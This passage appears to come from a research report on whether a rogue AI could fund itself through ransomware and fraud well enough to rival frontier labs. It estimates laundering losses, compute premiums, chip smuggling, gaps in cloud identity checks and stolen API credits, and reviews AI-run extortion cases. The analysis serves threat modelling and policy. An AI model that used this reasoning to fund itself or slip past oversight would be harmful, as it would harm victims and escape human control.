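Training data is a smaller obstacle for an actor that trails the frontier, because it can train its model on the output of better ones. There is weak evidence that established developers do this. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, although Denain and Wu point out that the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

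A large cluster may be the hardest thing to buy. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together and linked by very fast connections. Agents mostly work independently and can run on small groups of chips from many providers. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 11 million chip-hours, or about 17 months on the 900 chips that the smallest budget would cover. Finishing in three months would take about 5,100 connected chips, and an order that large would be conspicuous in a market where capacity is scarce.

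Slow connections also raise costs. The H800, a version of the H100 used by Chinese developers, has the same peak speed but weaker memory and connections, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilization. A drop in utilization from 25% to 15% would raise the cost of the same run from $28 million to $47 million.

### How little some attacks need

Compute is hardly a constraint for several kinds of digital crime. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organization RAND, estimated the compute needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake campaigns.

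Puri based each simulated campaign on a historical case to keep its size realistic. The disinformation example follows a campaign of about 50,000–100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio and measured how much computation and memory speed each piece needed on an Nvidia V100, a data center chip older than the H100. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri randomly varied uncertain details, such as image size and message length, over many simulations and reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

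A single V100 or an M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, could handle much of that range. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri says they would cost a few thousand dollars secondhand. Even $10,000 is 0.05% of the smallest test budget.

The study also measured ordinary uses of AI, including speech transcription, spam detection and protein research. Each needed more compute than any of the simulated campaigns. An attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the compute for one typical academic experiment. A limit on compute low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block a lot of legitimate work.

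Small models have improved quickly as well. Puri collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model whose developers tuned it to do well on them.

These results cover only producing content, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully. A fraudster also needs targets, accounts and a way to collect the money. The study also did not test agents that plan and act on their own for days, as an AI running a ransomware business would have to. The Firefox test is closer to that kind of work, and it cost about $1,000 per success with a much more capable model.

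Puri also considers the objection that limits on compute would at least stop attackers from operating on a larger scale. Scale matters for some harms, such as mass surveillance, but a modest campaign can still have a large effect. This matters for the niche-player argument because an actor's share of the world's compute is a poor guide to the damage it can do with methods that need almost no compute.

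### The three senses of growth

All three budgets are far more than an actor needs for sense (a), to keep running and make copies. The practical minimum depends on memory, because a model's files must fit on the chips that run it. If a large open-weight model needs sixteen H100s, the yearly rent is about $350,000. Two ransoms at S-RM's average would more than cover that, and the sixteen chips could run up to about 230 agents at once. Only trouble in obtaining or spending the money could rule this out, whatever the premises about frontier spending.

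Sense (b) covers two very different projects. Every test budget would cover adapting an open-weight model, and most versions of that project would cost only a small part of $20 million. Developing new models at the level of MiniMax or Z.ai takes something like the $200 million budget every year, along with skilled staff and access to a large cluster. A leading ransomware group earns that much only in an exceptional year and has to share most of it with affiliates. Chips used for research also can't run agents at the same time, so an actor that spent the whole $200 million on research would have nothing left to run its 130,000 agents.

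None of the budgets comes close to sense (c). OpenAI added about 1.3 million H100-equivalents during 2025, or roughly 3,600 a day. At that rate, it took about six hours to add as much compute as the smallest budget could rent, and ten and a half days to match the largest. Matching what $3 billion, the ceiling for ransomware income, could rent would take 38 days.

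## Turning criminal money into chips and rented computing

A ransomware group can't spend ransom money as easily as Anthropic spends revenue. It has to pay launderers, it may lose money to the police, and it needs a supplier who will deal with a customer in hiding. These obstacles are the basis for the niche-player argument's third premise, that criminals pay at least the market price for compute.

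### The conversion rate

The losses can be combined into a conversion rate: the market value of the compute an actor actually gets to use, divided by the ransoms it collected. At a rate of 1, every dollar of ransom becomes a dollar of compute. The rate is

r × (1 − f) × (1 − s) × (1 − v) × (1 − l) / (1 + m)

where

- r is the share of the ransoms left after affiliates and the other costs of the attacks
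- f is the laundering fee
- s is the share of the money that authorities freeze or seize
- v is the loss from a fall in cryptocurrency prices
- m is the premium over the market price of compute
- l is the share of the purchased compute that the actor loses before using it.

### Laundering, seizures and price swings

Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports a 2020 total of $10 billion. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, or about $44 million a day. At that rate they could process a year of ransoms in 19 days, so a shortage of laundering services is unlikely to hold a ransomware group back.

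These networks may be much larger still. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites both Chainalysis's figure and a finding by TRM, another blockchain analysis company, that they processed over $100 billion. Police action has not removed the supply for long. Kim (2026) reports that, according to Chainalysis, enforcement against Huione, a marketplace for laundering services, was disruptive, but the vendors moved elsewhere.

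All of these totals measure the money launderers handle, not the fees they charge, so the example below assumes a fee of 10%, with 5% and 30% as the extremes.

Losses to freezing and seizure vary widely between payments. In June 2021 US authorities recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins (85%) that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid its attackers a month earlier. Few gangs lose that much of a ransom, and many lose nothing. The estimate here reuses the earlier 10% allowance for a group's seizure losses as its middle value, though that figure is still a guess.

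Colonial Pipeline's payment was worth about $4.4 million when the company made it, but the recovered coins were worth only about $2.3 million. Bitcoin had lost almost 40% of its value in a month. Gangs are exposed to such price swings only between receiving the coins and spending them. Prices also rise, and over many payments the gains and losses should roughly cancel out. A group saving for a large purchase is more exposed, because it must either hold coins for months or convert them early and keep a large sum of ordinary money somewhere.

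### Premiums and lost equipment

The best evidence on what hidden buyers pay comes from the trade in AI chips that US export rules bar from China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though individual deals vary more widely. One broker sold chips for $230 million that cost $180 million from the manufacturer, a markup of 28%, while another sold $50 million worth of chips for $103 million.

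*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times report from July 2025, found a similar premium. A rack with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for up to $489,000, about 50% above the usual US price. The racks had cost at least an eighth more two months earlier, when they first arrived in large numbers.

A ransomware group might pay more than these buyers because anyone who knowingly supplies it risks prosecution almost anywhere, whereas selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so the last seller in the chain takes little risk. It might pay less if it is in a country that can import chips freely, because it would not have to pay for smuggling. Renting also avoids the hardware premium, although the median price without a contract is about 36% above the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier.

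Governments can also seize equipment after the buyer has paid for it. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme that exported or tried to export Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, equal to almost a third of that sum.

An owner has far more to lose than a renter. Suppose police have a one-in-four chance each year of finding a hidden site whose chips would last five years, and that any raid comes at the end of a year. The owner can then expect to use

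(1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴) / 5 = 61%

of what it bought. A renter who pays by the month and faces the same odds loses at most one month's rent when the provider closes the account, or about 2% of a year's spending on average. Renting is therefore the cheaper choice for an actor that expects trouble, even at a higher hourly price.

### From $200 million in ransoms to working chips

The worked example follows an AI that does every job itself and rents its compute. With the same costs as before, it keeps 83% of its ransoms, or $166 million out of $200 million, before any seizures. The middle column uses the values discussed above and a 50% premium. In the other two columns, several percentages are guesses meant to cover a wide range.

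| Millions of dollars left after each step | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Costs of the attacks | 166 | 166 | 166 |
| Laundering fee (5%, 10%, 30%) | 158 | 149 | 116 |
| Frozen or seized money (5%, 10%, 30%) | 150 | 134 | 81 |
| Fall in cryptocurrency prices (0%, 0%, 20%) | 150 | 134 | 65 |
| Premium on compute (0%, 50%, 100%) | 150 | 90 | 33 |
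| Lost accounts (2%, 5%, 30%) | 147 | 85 | 23 |
| **Conversion rate** | **0.73** | **0.43** | **0.11** |
| H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour | 6,700 | 3,900 | 1,040 |

In the middle case, $200 million in ransoms becomes $85 million of compute. That rents 3,900 H100s, compared with the 9,100 that $200 million would rent without any losses. The premium is the largest single loss, at about $45 million. A human operator who gives affiliates 80% of each ransom would end up with about $17 million of compute, a conversion rate of 0.09.

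Running all 9,100 H100s for a year would take about $470 million in ransoms at the middle rate, close to LockBit's alleged lifetime total.

At the middle rate, $200 million in ransoms covers 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized compute bill instead of 0.5%, which hardly changes the comparison with a frontier lab. Even the 1,040 H100s in the unfavorable case could run about 15,000 agents on an efficient open-weight model. The losses matter most to an actor that wants to develop its own models. The $85 million would just cover three training runs of 10^25 operations, but is well short of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

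### Why larger purchases are harder

The table applies one set of percentages to the whole sum, but the conversion rate probably falls as the budget grows. Few people have reason to ask about a customer who rents a few machines. Someone building a data center must sign a contract with a power company, get permits from local authorities and order chips that many other buyers want. The power company, the authorities and the chip seller will each want to know who owns the site.

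Electricity use makes large sites conspicuous. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) calculates that $2.5 billion worth of AI servers needs over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. At the same ratio, servers worth $20 million need about 0.8 megawatts, and servers worth $820 million need at least 33.

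Chip companies also look more closely at big orders. Epoch AI describes a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. An actor that spent the $200 million budget on hardware all at once would place a larger order. Closer scrutiny makes a purchase riskier and more expensive, but the inspection apparently did not stop the $120 million deal, since Epoch AI includes its 2,400 chips in a list that leaves out attempts known to have failed.

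Smaller purchases are routine in China's gray market. Epoch AI cites a vendor who told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. At the $50,000 a chip implied by the appliance company's order, $20 million would buy 400. Purchase size is therefore a much weaker obstacle for the smallest budget than for the other two, and weaker still for an actor that only runs agents, because they can run on chips in different places.

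### Identity rules for cloud customers

The United States has no general rule in force that requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one on January 29, 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would require US providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, let the department restrict access for certain foreigners or countries, and require providers to report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the plan to the know-your-customer checks that other industries already carry out. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

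The rules that did take effect are about China and other restricted countries.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Customers it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on licensed chip sales to China | in force, published in January 2026 | remote users of the chips sold |
| Remote-access rule | in force since November 19, 2026 | large customers headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo |
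| Customer identification for cloud companies | proposed in January 2024, not enacted | foreign customers of US providers and their resellers |

Under the January rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company in China that receives licensed chips must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely.

The November rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a gap in the controls on physical shipments, since Chinese companies could use restricted chips through data centers in third countries.

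According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a license if they know that a data center will use their chips to provide companies from the listed countries with more computing than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

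A provider that wants to comply must find out where its large customers are headquartered, which makes it harder for an unknown company to rent thousands of chips without being questioned. But the rule concerns nationality and size, so it does not require a provider to check whether a customer's money came from crime, and it has little effect on a customer who rents fifty chips. Providers must still screen customers against sanctions lists, and they can run their own checks. For small rentals, the law is less of an obstacle than the third premise might suggest, so the favorable column is more realistic at that scale.

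### Chips that reached hidden buyers

The smuggling of AI chips to China is the strongest evidence that an operation can be both secret and large. In the largest court case, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says that at least $510 million worth went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. That is more than half of what ransomware victims worldwide pay in a year.

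The manufacturer was Super Micro. Its co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

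The $160 million scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025. A Houston company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the owner faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026. In another case, US authorities arrested the operator of a technology company over $300 million worth of servers allegedly sent to China in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026).

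Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, may be a larger case, but the evidence is disputed. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

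| Case | Sum | Period | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion imported, part of it in question | 2023 to 2025 | criminal investigation, company denies smuggling |
| Super Micro servers | about $2.5 billion | 2024 to 2025 | one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | operator arrested |
| Aperia | about $250 million | not stated | chief executive pleaded not guilty |
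| Hao Global | at least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 | guilty pleas, over $50 million seized |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute and nearly 18 times what the whole ransomware economy could rent at face value. The estimate combines two methods:

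1. Epoch AI adds up the chips in public allegations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts them for claims that may be false or overstated, then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gives about 530,000.
2. It multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, then adds chips that bypass those sellers. This gives about 700,000.

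The result depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. If the median is right, police and reporters never learned of three-quarters of the smuggled chips.

These cases show that a hidden buyer can obtain compute in bulk, contrary to a strong version of the third premise. Several schemes ran for a year or more, and prosecutors usually acted after the chips had left. Grunewald notes that in most cases a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear business use for.

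But the buyers had advantages that a ransomware group lacks. Hao Global and its owner received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help fund the scheme, and Megaspeed reportedly borrowed from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, with its Malaysian business as collateral. Once the chips arrived, their owners could use them in ordinary data centers without hiding from the local police. None of these buyers is known to have relied on criminal income alone. They also paid well above the manufacturer's price, as expected under the premise.

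### Stolen compute

Theft is a separate objection to the premise, because a thief can get compute for almost nothing. An actor short of money could well steal it.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published a first-hand account of one such loss. In March 2026 attackers stole a credential for its account with an AI developer. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free, on publicly available models. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its own evaluations use so much AI. It then cut off the access, investigated, and found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive data. In May a second group probed METR's systems without success, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models.

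Other victims have reported comparable amounts. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a case from the security research team Unit 42 in which unauthorized use cost the victim nearly $1 million. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that a three-person company in Mexico, which normally paid $180 a month, was charged about $82,000 for two days of use in February 2026. The identity-security company Okta reports that a software architect received a $25,000 bill, and that some AI providers now detect the abuse and cut off affected accounts automatically.

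At about $50 per agent-hour, METR's $600,000 would have kept 24 frontier agents working for the three weeks. An actor would need 33 thefts of that size a year to match the $20 million budget, and almost one a day to match $200 million. The dollar amounts overstate the compute involved, because list prices are roughly five to nine times the cost of running a similar model on rented chips. At rental cost, the thieves used roughly $65,000 to $130,000 of compute.

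Stolen credits are also less flexible than rented chips. They give access to a developer's own model, with whatever safeguards it has, and the thief cannot use them to run a different model or train a new one. A human gang could still use them, and so could an AI system that needs help with particular tasks, but the AI couldn't use them to run itself unless it was the model on offer.

Criminals also trade in stolen access. Unit 42 found that they feed stolen credentials into gray-market services within minutes of obtaining them. If those services charge less than the developers do, their customers are buying AI below the market price, and the third premise is false for them. But the known thefts lasted days or weeks, so these customers would have to expect frequent interruptions.

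## Whether AI could make criminal income much larger

The fourth premise of the niche-player argument is that criminal income cannot grow fast enough to close the gap with a frontier lab. Ransomware income has been flat since 2024, but people still do most of the work. AI systems that took over this work could attack many more victims. They could also earn money from fraud or selling their labor, both far larger markets than ransomware.

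### What a 49-fold increase would take

Ransomware income is the product of three numbers:

income = victims × payment rate × average payment

For 2025, reasonable values are 11,500 victims, a payment rate of 24% and an average payment of $296,000, which give about $820 million in ransom income. The number of victims includes roughly 8,760 listed on leak sites and roughly 2,770 who probably paid and were never listed. The payment rate and average payment come from S-RM. A compute bill of $40 billion, close to Anthropic's annualized spending, is about 49 times that income.

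| Way to reach $40 billion | Victims | Payment rate | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025, for comparison ($0.82 billion)* | *11,500* | *24%* | *$296,000* |
| More victims only | 563,000 | 24% | $296,000 |
| Larger payments only | 11,500 | 24% | $14.5 million |
| Every victim pays, and there are more of them | 135,000 | 100% | $296,000 |
| All three rise about 3.7-fold | 42,000 | 88% | $1.08 million |

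The payment rate has the least room to grow because it cannot exceed 100%. If every victim Chainalysis counted had paid the 2025 average, the total would have been about $3 billion ($820 million divided by 28%). But leak sites leave out many of the victims who pay, so the true number of victims is higher and the true payment rate is probably lower. With S-RM's payment rate of 24%, the total would be $3.4 billion if every victim paid.

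Other payment rates change the result but don't raise it much. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) gives a worldwide rate of 54%, from the security company Proofpoint. At that rate, criminals would receive only $1.5 billion if every victim paid. Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) reports that fewer than 21% of victims paid in the cases that the response firm GuidePoint negotiated in the third quarter of 2026. Using that rate raises the total to about $3.9 billion, a tenth of the compute bill.

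Some victims pay more than once. Proofpoint found that 22% of the British organizations that paid a ransom faced another demand. Even if all of them paid the same amount again, income would rise by only about a fifth. A 49-fold increase would therefore have to come mostly from more victims or much richer ones.

These figures also leave out the money lost in turning ransoms into compute. At the middle conversion rate of 0.43, an actor would need $93 billion in ransoms to obtain $40 billion of compute, or 113 times what all the gangs took in 2025.

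### Why more attacks have not brought more money

The best evidence for a limit on ransomware income is that claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025 while payments stayed flat. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Corsin Camichel of eCrime.ch suggests that attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns".

The fall in the price of access to victims' networks, from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, suggests the same thing. Darkweb IQ attributes it to an oversupply created by competition, AI-assisted tools and large numbers of stolen login details. Private offers of access rose from 646 in January 2025 to 1,127 in June, then fell to 675 in January 2026.

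Ransomware gangs do not appear to be short of ways into networks. Access brokers received $14 million in 2025, which would buy about 32,000 ways into a network at $439 each, nearly three times the estimated number of ransomware victims. The real number of purchases was probably lower, because prices were higher for part of the year and brokers also buy from one another. Cheaper access would also save the gangs little, because brokers receive less than 2% of ransoms.

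Darkweb IQ says that verified access with control over a large company's whole network is an exception and remains expensive. Much of the cheap access is of limited use until someone extends it to more of the network. If AI agents can do that reliably, they will supply the kind of access that is still scarce.

AI tools can also find software flaws, but most ransomware attacks start in other ways. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. Exploited flaws were the root cause in only 18% of cases, down 14 percentage points from the year before, while malicious email and phishing together accounted for half. Coveware describes a current campaign against US law firms in which criminals deceive senior partners by phone and email. It expects the campaign to affect most of the country's 100 largest firms.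 AI can help write the emails and imitate the voices, but the campaign does not depend on software flaws.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* notes that defenders are experimenting with AI too. Defenders can reduce criminals' income without stopping every break-in. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that fewer victims pay partly because of better backups and detection software. A company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay a ransom, however skilled the attacker was.

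### Profit as the driver of criminal innovation

*Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, argues that technology rarely drives change in cybercrime. Criminals want profit, and they keep using a method as long as it works. They innovate when they lose a source of income or when a new method clearly pays better.

The history of ransomware supports this view. When the trade took off in the late 2010s, its software relied on many elements that banking malware had used for almost a decade, but gangs had changed how they did business. They shifted their attacks from individuals to organizations that could afford larger ransoms, ran attacks by hand so they could tailor their demands, and divided the work among specialists. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap way to collect ransoms, and their recognizable brands helped persuade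 victims that paying would work.

RUSI doubts that AI systems which find more software flaws will do much to increase the number of ransomware victims, because attackers already have more vulnerable targets than they can use. When Cl0p stole data from more than a thousand organizations through MOVEit, it showed signs of struggling to manage so many victims. Most known criminal use of AI is mundane. In leaked chats, Black Basta's members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing emails, fixing software and checking stolen email addresses.

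This explains 2025 well but is a weaker guide to the future. RUSI says widespread use of AI agents is unlikely unless existing methods become much less profitable, and payment rates have already fallen to near-record lows. If gangs must carry out more attacks for the same money, they have a stronger reason to automate. The MOVEit example also supports the opposite conclusion, because Cl0p was short of people to handle victims and AI could do that work.

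The argument applies least to a rogue AI. A human gang can ignore a new tool while its old methods still make money, but a rogue AI that has to fund itself can only use methods that an AI can carry out.

RUSI expects AI to raise income first by helping criminals exploit data they have already stolen. Gangs often take whole databases and lack the staff or language skills to find the damaging parts. A group called FulcrumSec used a language model to search a victim's data for material to use in negotiations. In March 2026, criminals opened Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for data stolen in ransomware attacks. Income from its sales would be in addition to ransom totals, but there is little evidence yet of how much anyone earns there.

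### Smaller victims and tailored demands

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make the most detailed case that AI will change the economics of attacks. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The authors start with a simple model of what an attack is worth:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

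Because the upfront cost is high, attackers usually either hit many victims with the same generic attack or spend a lot of effort on one rich target. Software with only a few thousand users is often easier to attack, but it offers too few victims to justify a person's time. If AI makes that work cheap, attackers can profit from obscure software and tailor their demands to each victim.

The researchers tested the second possibility on half a million emails from about 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A traditional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600 and was right more than 95% of the time. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the traditional tool, so it paid off only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Without human help, a model also found evidence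 of an executive's affair that a criminal could use for blackmail.

Some of these attacks were too expensive to use widely in 2025, but the paper predicted that costs would fall. It also judged that models were not yet as good as human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, but progress since then has weakened that judgment. By autumn 2026, Z.ai's open-weight model could produce working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

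How small a victim can be before an attack stops paying follows from the cost:

smallest worthwhile ransom = cost per victim / payment rate

If 24% of victims pay and the cost per victim is $10,000, the ransom has to be at least $42,000 for the attacker to break even. If the cost falls to $1,000, a ransom of $4,200 is enough. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype that used about $0.70 of AI per run, and argues that such automation makes small victims profitable. The $0.70 excludes failed attempts, negotiation and collecting the money, so a real attack would cost more.

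Small victims also pay small ransoms. Suppose an AI attacks 115,000 of them, ten times the estimated number of ransomware victims in 2025, and 24% pay $5,000 each. It would collect $138 million, about Qilin's estimated annual income. Reaching $40 billion this way would take 33 million victims a year. Attacking small victims with AI could therefore add as much income as a leading ransomware group earns, but not enough to fund a frontier lab.

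Lower costs add little to income from existing victims. In the earlier example, an AI that spent $10,000 per victim on inference kept 75% of the ransom money. If inference were free, it would keep about 87%.

### AI-run extortion so far

Public cases show AI taking over large parts of attacks, but they contain little evidence of higher income.

| Case | What AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extortion, 2025 | helped one hacker steal data from at least 17 organizations | demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
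| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | ran most of a ransomware attack | destroyed data, and payment could not have restored it |
| Aur0ra, discovered August 2026 | moved through networks and gained wider control | three of the victims later appeared on the leak site |
| 3AM, September 2026 | probably handled repeated attempts at technical tasks | spread from one British school to others |

In the 2025 case, the hacker used Anthropic's coding tool and affected the 17 organizations within about a month, according to The Japan Times (2025). If the hacker had kept up that pace for a year, and 24% of victims had paid an average of $287,500 (the midpoint of the demands), the income would have been about $14 million. This estimate is on the high side because victims often negotiate a lower price. Still, that income would put one person with an AI tool within reach of the smallest test budget.

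The cloud security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the operator of what it considers the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items and deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the encrypted items by paying.

The agent may not have been able to collect a ransom either. The Bitcoin address in its demand is a well-known example from developer documentation, which the model might have reproduced from its training data. It is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and Sysdig could not tell whether the attacker controlled it.

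Sysdig's claim that AI ran the attack from end to end is disputed. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel argues that a human directed the model and behaved like an amateur. RUSI also says that a human chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. Both sides can accept that the model did much of the technical work, and neither has reported that the attack made money.

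Mistakes like these could reduce income for other attackers too. Victims pay a ransom for encrypted files only if they expect to get them back. If AI lets many unskilled criminals launch attacks that permanently destroy data, more victims will conclude that paying is pointless.

An established gang had more success with its AI agents. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes evidence that Sophos recovered from the group behind Aur0ra. The group's operators gave agents a foothold in victims' networks, and the agents then searched for passwords and gained high-level control in some of those networks. This step turns cheap access into valuable access. Humans still handled the initial break-in and launched the ransomware. Sophos considers it highly likely that other gangs will adopt agents.

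Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, judges from the attacker's timing that the 3AM case also combined human and AI work. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it was a small correction or a complete rewrite, while new tasks took minutes to begin. That pattern fits a person choosing the tasks and a model working through the errors. But investigators never gained access to the attacker's machine and could not identify a model, and the toolkit contained nothing new.

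Surveys suggest that AI is already common in ransomware attacks. When the security company Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals, 84% of victims said that attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Victims are poorly placed to know this, given how little Bitdefender's investigators could establish about the 3AM attack. But if the figure is roughly right, AI has become widespread while payment rates have stayed low. Using AI for part of an attack has evidently not been enough to increase income several-fold.

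Full automation could have a different effect, because it would let one actor run many more attacks at once. According to research by the security company Sygnia, reported by Axios, a lone hacker used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. A small group that worked this fast could carry out several times as many attacks, but it would still have to find victims willing to pay.

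### Larger criminal markets

As a yardstick for criminal income, ransomware is on the small side, because several other kinds of online crime bring in far more.

| Source of income | Latest yearly total | Compared with 2025 ransoms | Share of a $40 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, worldwide | $820 million | 1 | 2% |
| Business email fraud reported to the FBI | $3.05 billion | 4 times | 8% |
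| Cryptocurrency theft, worldwide | more than $3.4 billion | 4 times | 9% |
| Investment fraud reported to the FBI | $8.6 billion | 10 times | 22% |
| Cryptocurrency scams, worldwide | $14 billion so far, $17 billion projected | 17 to 21 times | 35–43% |
| Money stolen or extorted from individuals, GovAI estimate | about $200 billion | about 240 times | 500% |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. CyberScoop reports that cryptocurrency was the main channel for investment fraud in the FBI's data, so some of those losses also appear in the worldwide total for cryptocurrency scams.

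In business email fraud, a criminal impersonates someone such as a supplier or an executive and persuades an employee to send money. Most of the money moves by wire transfer, which is a disadvantage for a rogue AI because it would need bank accounts and banks can sometimes stop or reverse a transfer.

Investment fraud suits an AI better than ransomware does. It can require long conversations with each victim, and AI lowers the cost of those conversations. Victims also often pay in cryptocurrency, which an AI can receive without a bank account. The $8.6 billion figure for investment fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

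Total cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose 26% to $20.877 billion in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI: Cybercrime Losses Neared $21 Billion in 2025*. The real losses are higher, because the FBI counts only what people report. The gap is extreme for ransomware, where the FBI recorded $32.3 million in losses for 2025, whereas FinCEN found $734 million in payments for 2024.

Evidence that AI raises criminal income is stronger for fraud than for ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that victims lost nearly $893 million to AI-enabled fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's first count of such losses. That is more than the ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, so the average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

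Chainalysis found that AI-enabled cryptocurrency scams were 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since the most successful criminals could also be the most likely to buy new tools. If AI did cause all of it, and every cryptocurrency scammer became 4.5 times as profitable, scams could bring in over $60 billion a year. But scammers compete for victims' limited savings, so a method that works for some scammers would probably earn each of them less if all scammers used it.

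The $17 billion figure in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) is a projection. ForkLog reports that Chainalysis had counted $14 billion for 2025 and had earlier raised its 2024 total from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. Growth between the first estimates for each year, $9.9 billion and $14 billion, is 41%, rather than the 17% in PYMNTS's headline.

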